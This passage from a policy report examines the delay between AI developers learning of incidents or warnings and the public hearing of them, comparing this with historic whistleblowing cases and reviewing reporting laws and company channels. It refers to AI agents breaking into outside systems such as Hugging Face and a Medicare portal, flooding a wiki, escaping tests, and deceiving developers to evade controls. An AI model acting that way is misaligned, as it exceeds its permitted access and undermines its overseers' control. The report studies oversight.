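| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June 2026 | 12 August at the latest | 24 September | 97 days | at least 43 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | about 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | about 10 days | 1 day |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | from 24 May | possibly 21 June | 4 September | 103 days | 75 days if counted from 21 June |
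| Oldest of OpenAI's six cases | October 2025 | unknown | 16 September 2026 | about 11 months | unknown |
| Three break-ins (Anthropic) | from April 2026 | late July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | about a week at most |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | 9 September | about 8 months | 9 to 39 days |
| Irregular's tests (Google) | May | late July | 18 September | about 4 months | 7 to 8 weeks |

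### Warnings by staff

All of these incidents left traces in a computer log, but an employee's warning may exist only in an email that nobody outside the company can search for. Staff at AI developers have been warning about their employers for years, but few of their warnings have known dates for both when they were raised internally and when they became public.

The earliest incident with a usable date is a security breach at OpenAI, in which a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology and took details from it. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. The New York Times made the breach public on 4 July 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*. The lag was about 15 months, none of it spent escalating the breach to executives, because they knew from the start.

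OpenAI said nothing because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and because it did not consider the breach a threat to national security. Zhang called the silence a troubling lack of transparency. OpenAI's reasoning covers the people whose data it held, but the theft also showed how well the company could protect its technology, and governments and the public had their own reasons to care about that.

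In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia whose conversations had involved gun violence. Employees discussed whether to alert the police, but the company decided the account did not meet its threshold for doing so. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI contacted the police afterwards, and The Wall Street Journal reported the employees' discussion later that month, about eight months after it took place.

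The delay in notifying the police matters more than the full eight months, because the police, unlike the general public, could have acted on a warning. Whether OpenAI should have called them is less clear than it seems in hindsight. A company with hundreds of millions of users sees many violent conversations, almost none of which lead to a killing, and reporting them all would send police to many harmless people's homes. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many other accounts looked as alarming that month.

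OpenAI's exit agreements probably delayed public warnings from former employees. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. Facebook's best-known whistleblowers testified after leaving the company, so agreements like these restrict the people most likely to speak out.

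AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, has published summaries of 22 cases at AI and technology companies, six named and 16 anonymous. Most of the named whistleblowers had first raised their concerns inside their companies. Six of the anonymous cases involve OpenAI and five involve xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. AIWI also relays a report that OpenAI built a tool to work out which employees had seen leaked information.

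The collection shows what insiders worry about, such as shortened safety testing and children's exposure to sexual content, but it is less useful for judging how well speaking out works. Although AIWI found that every named case had some effect on the company, a warning that had none would seldom have become known well enough to be included. AIWI also relied on public reports and did not ask the companies for their side.

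### Why the delays look short

Part of the difference from the older cases is real, because an AI agent that breaks into a company or fills a wiki with posts leaves evidence on computers the developer doesn't own. Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI knew there was anything to disclose, and the researchers who exposed the wiki posts used a public edit history. In the older cases, outsiders could not have reconstructed Teague's survey or Merck's count of deaths.

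The developers could also admit these incidents without risking bankruptcy, since no one has shown that the incidents did much lasting damage. DuPont and the tobacco companies faced enormous liabilities and had much more to gain from waiting. A developer that learned its main product was causing serious injuries would be in their position, and its quick admission of a break-in during testing is weak evidence of what it would do then.

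The older figures also differ in that they start from memos and emails in which people described a danger, while most of the AI figures start from a log entry. The two staff cases took eight and 15 months, which is closer to Ed Pierson's 18 months at Boeing or the 22 months for Facebook's slides than to the weeks in the table above.

Even comparisons between incidents are unreliable, because they include only incidents that have already come out, a bias called truncation. Suppose incidents at AI developers took 10 years on average to become public. About 5 percent of those from six months ago would be public by now, and those would have taken three months on average. The Medicare breach happened almost six months ago and took 97 days to become public, which is close to that average. We therefore can't tell from the dates of the known incidents whether nearly all incidents come out within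 months or nearly all are still hidden.

Anthropic's search of 481 million records is better evidence on this point than any date, because it covered both known and unknown incidents. If it was thorough, few break-ins as serious as the known four remain hidden in those records. The search could not have found a memo from an engineer who was overruled after warning that a model was unsafe. If such a memo was written in April 2023, when OpenAI's executives told their staff about the hacker, and took as long to surface as the median first warning in the five older cases, it would become public in early 2030.

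## Disclosure channels at AI developers, and the case for faster ones

California and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to report some dangers to officials within days, and OpenAI and Anthropic have added voluntary channels. Most of the legal duties begin only after serious harm has happened, whereas many internal warnings in the older cases warned of harm that had not happened yet. Officials seldom have to publish the reports they receive.

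| Channel | What starts it | Time allowed | Who receives the report | Whether the public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, incident report | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | No, only an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
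| California, risk summary | The calendar | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | State emergency office | No |
| New York, from 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | A new state office | Only through the office's yearly report |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware of a serious incident | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | No |
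| OpenAI, staff concerns | Someone raises a concern | 30 days for an update on misconduct, no limit for AI safety | OpenAI's compliance team | No |
| OpenAI, misbehaving models | An employee flags a case | 6 or 12 business days, no fixed limit for complex cases | The public | Yes |
| Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | The assessors' own findings | The assessors decide, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | The public | Yes, after any redactions |

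### California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but only those with yearly revenue above $500 million can be fined.

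*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries that follow a loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The developer must report this only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

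OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and California said the attack fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto his broader bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September it also called for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

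Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The legislature exempted them from the state's public records law on the grounds that they might contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office's first yearly summary, due from January 2027, will combine the incidents and leave out names.

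The quarterly risk summaries are harder to postpone because they are due whether or not anyone decides that something has gone wrong. They cover any assessment the developer has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. But the developer writes them and need not include the underlying data.

The law grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" policy. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify anything. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

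Events in 2026 partly support that prediction. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, pointed out that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Later that month California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation that had begun with the Hugging Face breach (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The watchdog's criticism and the state's investigation both began with facts that outsiders could already see. In November the attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

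The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Even if that fine were certain, a developer would still profit from any delay worth more than $1 million to it, provided silence had no other consequence. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. But according to Hochul's announcement, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so the time it spends deciding does not count. The same is true for American vehicle makers. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that Illinois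 has a similar framework. They also warn that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the deadlines run from when a developer becomes aware of the incident, and that a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the incident categories.

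OpenAI reported the wiki to the European Commission, though Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the law may not have required this, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and the damage to property was slight. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a developer to report a doubtful case. Developers that sign the code must consider near misses when they review their own risks, but they don't have to report them, and all the O-ring damage before January 1986 consisted of near misses.

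### Which insiders have legal protection

SB 53 forbids developers to punish "covered employees" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If an employee sues over a dismissal and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

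The term covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Roger Boisjoly would probably have qualified if equivalent laws had existed for other industries. Richard Cook, the budget analyst whose memo first alerted the public to the O-rings, probably would not have, and neither would Frances Haugen, who did not work on teenagers' mental health. California still protects other employees who report violations of the law, but that protection is little help when the dangerous conduct is legal.

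The law does not protect a covered employee who goes to a newspaper. The European Union's whistleblower directive sometimes does, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who go public because of an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or because they reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence if they go to an authority. Otherwise they must first report to an authority and give it three months to respond, or six in justified cases. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) suggests that an unanswered internal report may satisfy this last condition, but the directive requires a report to an authority as well.

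The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators or Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would therefore cover many dangers that break no law and fall below California's threshold of 50 people. Unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

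### What the companies have promised

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Under its January 2026 policy, the company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, assign an investigator, and give an update within 30 days. For an AI safety concern, the compliance team consults experts to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information. The policy says this is not a formal investigation and sets no time limit for it. An intentional breach of the company's AI safety rules counts as misconduct, so it goes through the stronger misconduct process.

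Lawrence Mulloy's waivers of the O-ring launch constraint might have passed OpenAI's check for safety concerns. He was the official responsible, he had the data on the damage, and it had been discussed in several reviews. Checking who made a decision and what information they had cannot reveal that everyone involved has come to accept the same danger.

OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. This is a clear improvement on the exit agreements OpenAI dropped in 2024, but leaks to the media still count as misconduct. OpenAI also asks contractors to take most misconduct concerns to their own employer first. Under a similar rule, Boisjoly would have been asked to start with Thiokol, his own employer.

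Of these channels, only the one OpenAI announced in September 2026 has a deadline for telling the public about misbehaving models. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a case. OpenAI will publish it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer. The Hugging Face breach, the Medicare portal and the wiki all involved third parties, so the cases that matter most to outsiders will usually have no fixed deadline. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company.

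The timetable also does not help until somebody notices the behaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the company's first six reports as covering behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. The oldest case dated from October 2025, so if this description is accurate, nobody recognised it for more than four months.

OpenAI also decides for itself which incidents the law requires it to report. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company investigates an incident, assesses whether any reporting duty applies and then sends the authorities what is required.

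SB 53 requires Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Each company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with its directors every quarter. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also let staff anonymously report breaches to a designated officer. In it, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google's general code of conduct directs staff to a manager, human resources or a helpline, and forbids retaliation.

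Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR now have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

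OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these assessors depend on the developers' consent.

### The argument for faster disclosure

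The argument has four premises:

1. Internal channels alone seldom made past warnings public before people were harmed.
2. The causes of those delays also exist at AI developers.
3. Outside recipients, deadlines and protection for insiders shorten the delay.
4. The benefit of hearing sooner is greater than the cost.

If all four are true, AI developers should not rely on internal channels alone. Each premise needs some qualification.

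**Internal channels.** Most of the warnings in the five older cases reached someone with the power to act, but the public heard of them only through leaks, lawsuits or inquiries.

These famous cases are a biased sample, and internal channels may solve most problems before anyone outside hears of them. That is a reason to use internal channels to fix problems, but not to rely on them to inform the public. An outside channel is for cases where the people in charge have heard a warning and decided not to act on it, because an internal channel can't take the warning any further.

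OpenAI's handling of the wiki already resembles Marshall's handling of O-ring erosion. AI developers also compete to release models, and their own employees decide whether an incident is serious enough to report.

AI incidents have become public within weeks or months rather than decades, which suggests that the causes of delay are weaker in this industry. This is a good reason to expect short delays for incidents that outsiders can see, but not for an internal memo arguing that a model is unsafe to release.

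The incentives to disclose warnings may also be weakening. Once a state accuses a company of deceptive safety claims, any internal document that contradicts those claims can be used against the company in court. OpenAI's lawyers now have some of the same reasons for caution that cigarette companies' lawyers had. But the lawsuit could also shorten delays, because discovery can force OpenAI to hand over documents it would not have published.

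**Outside channels.** Software companies fixed flaws much faster once the flaws were public. Project Zero's 90-day deadline worked well partly because the team already had the information and could publish it without asking permission. Rewards and better unemployment benefits have also made employees more likely to report wrongdoing.

A warning can also stall after it reaches someone outside the company. The FAA kept its estimate of future 737 MAX crashes from the public for a year, and NHTSA's staff reviewed the evidence on the Cobalt twice without opening an investigation. A report under SB 53 could stay confidential indefinitely. Telling a regulator shortens the notification delay, but only a duty to publish, or someone else who is free to publish, limits the publication delay.

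Outside assessors could help here even if there are only a few of them. In the simple model of leaks applied to Facebook's research, a danger known to 20 employees, each with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of disclosing it, had a median wait of about 35 years. If six assessors also learn of it, and each has an independent 20 percent chance per year of publishing, the combined yearly rate is

6 × 0.223 + 20 × 0.001 = 1.36

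A 20 percent yearly chance corresponds to a rate of −ln 0.8 = 0.223. The median wait falls to 0.69 / 1.36, or about six months. But assessors who work as a team will probably decide together, and if all six count as one person, the wait is just under three years. That is still far less than 35 years, but it depends on the assessors seeing the warning.

**Benefits and costs.** Most warnings will turn out to be wrong or minor. Suppose that one report in 100 describes a real danger, and that each takes $20,000 worth of staff time to review. Finding the real one costs

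100 × 20,000 = $2 million

If early notice lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, it is worth $10 million, five times the $2 million cost of the reviews. If each false alarm cost the developer and its customers $5 million, publishing every report immediately would be a mistake, because the 99 false alarms would cost $495 million. But if the reviewers recognise the real danger and dismiss 98 of the 99 false alarms, only two reports are published. The reviews and the one published false alarm then cost $7 million in total, which is still less than the $10 million benefit.

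These invented figures favour a confidential report followed by publication, but the result depends on the reviewers' skill. If reviewers missed the real danger half the time, the expected benefit would fall to $5 million and the scheme would no longer be worth its cost. The argument for faster reporting therefore also supports paying for reviewers who can understand the reports.

Publication can also help attackers. A developer can usually avoid this by describing the kind of failure and who was affected, but leaving out the method. Project Zero's early notices contain even less detail. Some weaknesses, however, are so simple that any useful description would reveal the method. Delaying publication until the repair is justified in those cases, preferably with a date after which the developer must explain any further delay.

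Trade secrets are a weaker reason for silence, because a company can usually report that a model escaped from a test without revealing how it trained the model. Sometimes the training method is itself the danger, and then the danger is hard to report without revealing the method. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they must publish, provided they describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years. The cigarette companies made many excessive claims of confidentiality, so someone independent, such as an assessor with an employee's access, needs to compare the published version with the original.

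Many AI risks break no law, but a reporting duty can still cover them if it is based on events instead of opinions. Such events include a model leaving its test environment and a decision to release a model over a safety team's written objection. Both can be reported without first deciding who was right. This would help address the possible criticism that legally protecting every worried employee would turn ordinary disagreements about when to release a model into legal disputes. Under OpenAI's policy, similarly, disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong.

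Disclosure can also lead people to write less down, which is the hardest harm to measure. Meta restricted its research after Haugen's leak, and a duty to disclose can discourage testing. Publishing the event and the decision instead of the internal memo would reduce this risk but not remove it. The fourth premise is therefore fairly secure for confidential reports of serious dangers and for publication after a review, but much weaker for immediate publication of everything staff write.

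### The channels tested on two old memos

Boisjoly's July 1985 memo and the April 2001 memo by Merck's statistician were both accurate and early enough to matter. The dates below are based on the assumptions that similar rules had applied to rockets and medicines, and that staff used each channel on the day of the memo.

| Channel | Boisjoly's memo, 31 July 1985 | Memo on Vioxx deaths, 8 April 2001 |
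|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | Public on 9 February 1986 | Full count to the FDA in 2003, public by April 2008 |
| California's incident report | 12 February 1986, after the accident, to officials only | Never |
| EU code of practice | 7 February 1986 at the latest, to officials only | 18 April 2001 at the latest, to officials only, if Merck accepted that the drug was responsible |
| California's quarterly report to directors | End of October 1985, inside the company | Early July 2001, inside the company |
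| EU protection for going public after telling an authority | 31 October 1985, or 31 January 1986 if the authority took six months | 8 July 2001, or 8 October if it took six months |
| OpenAI's timetable | 8 or 16 August 1985, or no fixed date if complex | 16 or 24 April 2001, or no fixed date if complex |
| Outside assessors | No fixed date | No fixed date |

California's incident report would not have helped in either case. Eroded O-rings had hurt nobody before 28 January 1986, so the 15-day deadline would have run from the accident and expired three days after the newspaper published the story. The Vioxx deaths would never have qualified, because they happened one at a time over months and not in a single incident. A chatbot that slowly harmed thousands of users would fall outside the definition for the same reason.

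The quarterly report to directors would have helped most with the earliest O-ring warning. If Leon Ray had sent his January 1978 memo through such a channel, NASA's leaders would have seen it by April. In fact, even the head of the booster project was not sent a copy of a similar memo until a year later. By 1985 the report would have added little, because Thiokol's vice president already had Boisjoly's memo and NASA headquarters received a briefing that August.

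Under OpenAI's timetable, the public could have read about the seals more than five months before the launch. But the case would probably have gone on the track with no fixed deadline, because it involved a contractor, its customer and a complicated technical dispute. If Boisjoly had reported to an outside authority and it had taken the full six months, his protection for going public would have begun three days after the crew died. He could have relied on the exception for imminent danger, but in August he was still comfortable with flying under normal conditions.

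Even timely publication might not have grounded the shuttle, since officials who knew about the erosion kept approving flights. But the astronauts would at least have known about it too, and could have asked questions that the managers had stopped asking.

The Vioxx memo is a harder test, because Merck did report the deaths to the FDA three months later, in a form that made them look less alarming. A developer could do the same in a quarterly summary under SB 53. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, but it exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith, and Merck would have said that its report met both conditions. Under the EU code, Merck would have had to report the deaths to the regulator within ten days, but only if it had accepted that the drug was responsible, and it told the FDA that the differences were most consistent with chance.

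With the protection of a law like SB 53, a Merck employee could have taken the memo straight to the FDA, but only if they distrusted the company's explanation enough to risk their career. OpenAI's timetable would have had a similar weakness at Merck, because managers who believed the explanation would have seen nothing to disclose, and an employee they overruled could have appealed only to more senior managers.

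Outside assessors would have had the best chance with Vioxx. A statistician with an employee's access could have seen the split of 34 deaths to 12 within weeks and checked it against the trial plan, which called for counting every patient. Study 078 continued for about two more years, so a report in the summer of 2001 could still have protected its participants. But this would have depended on the assessor's agreed scope. An assessor asked only whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach would have had no reason to look at deaths in an Alzheimer's trial.
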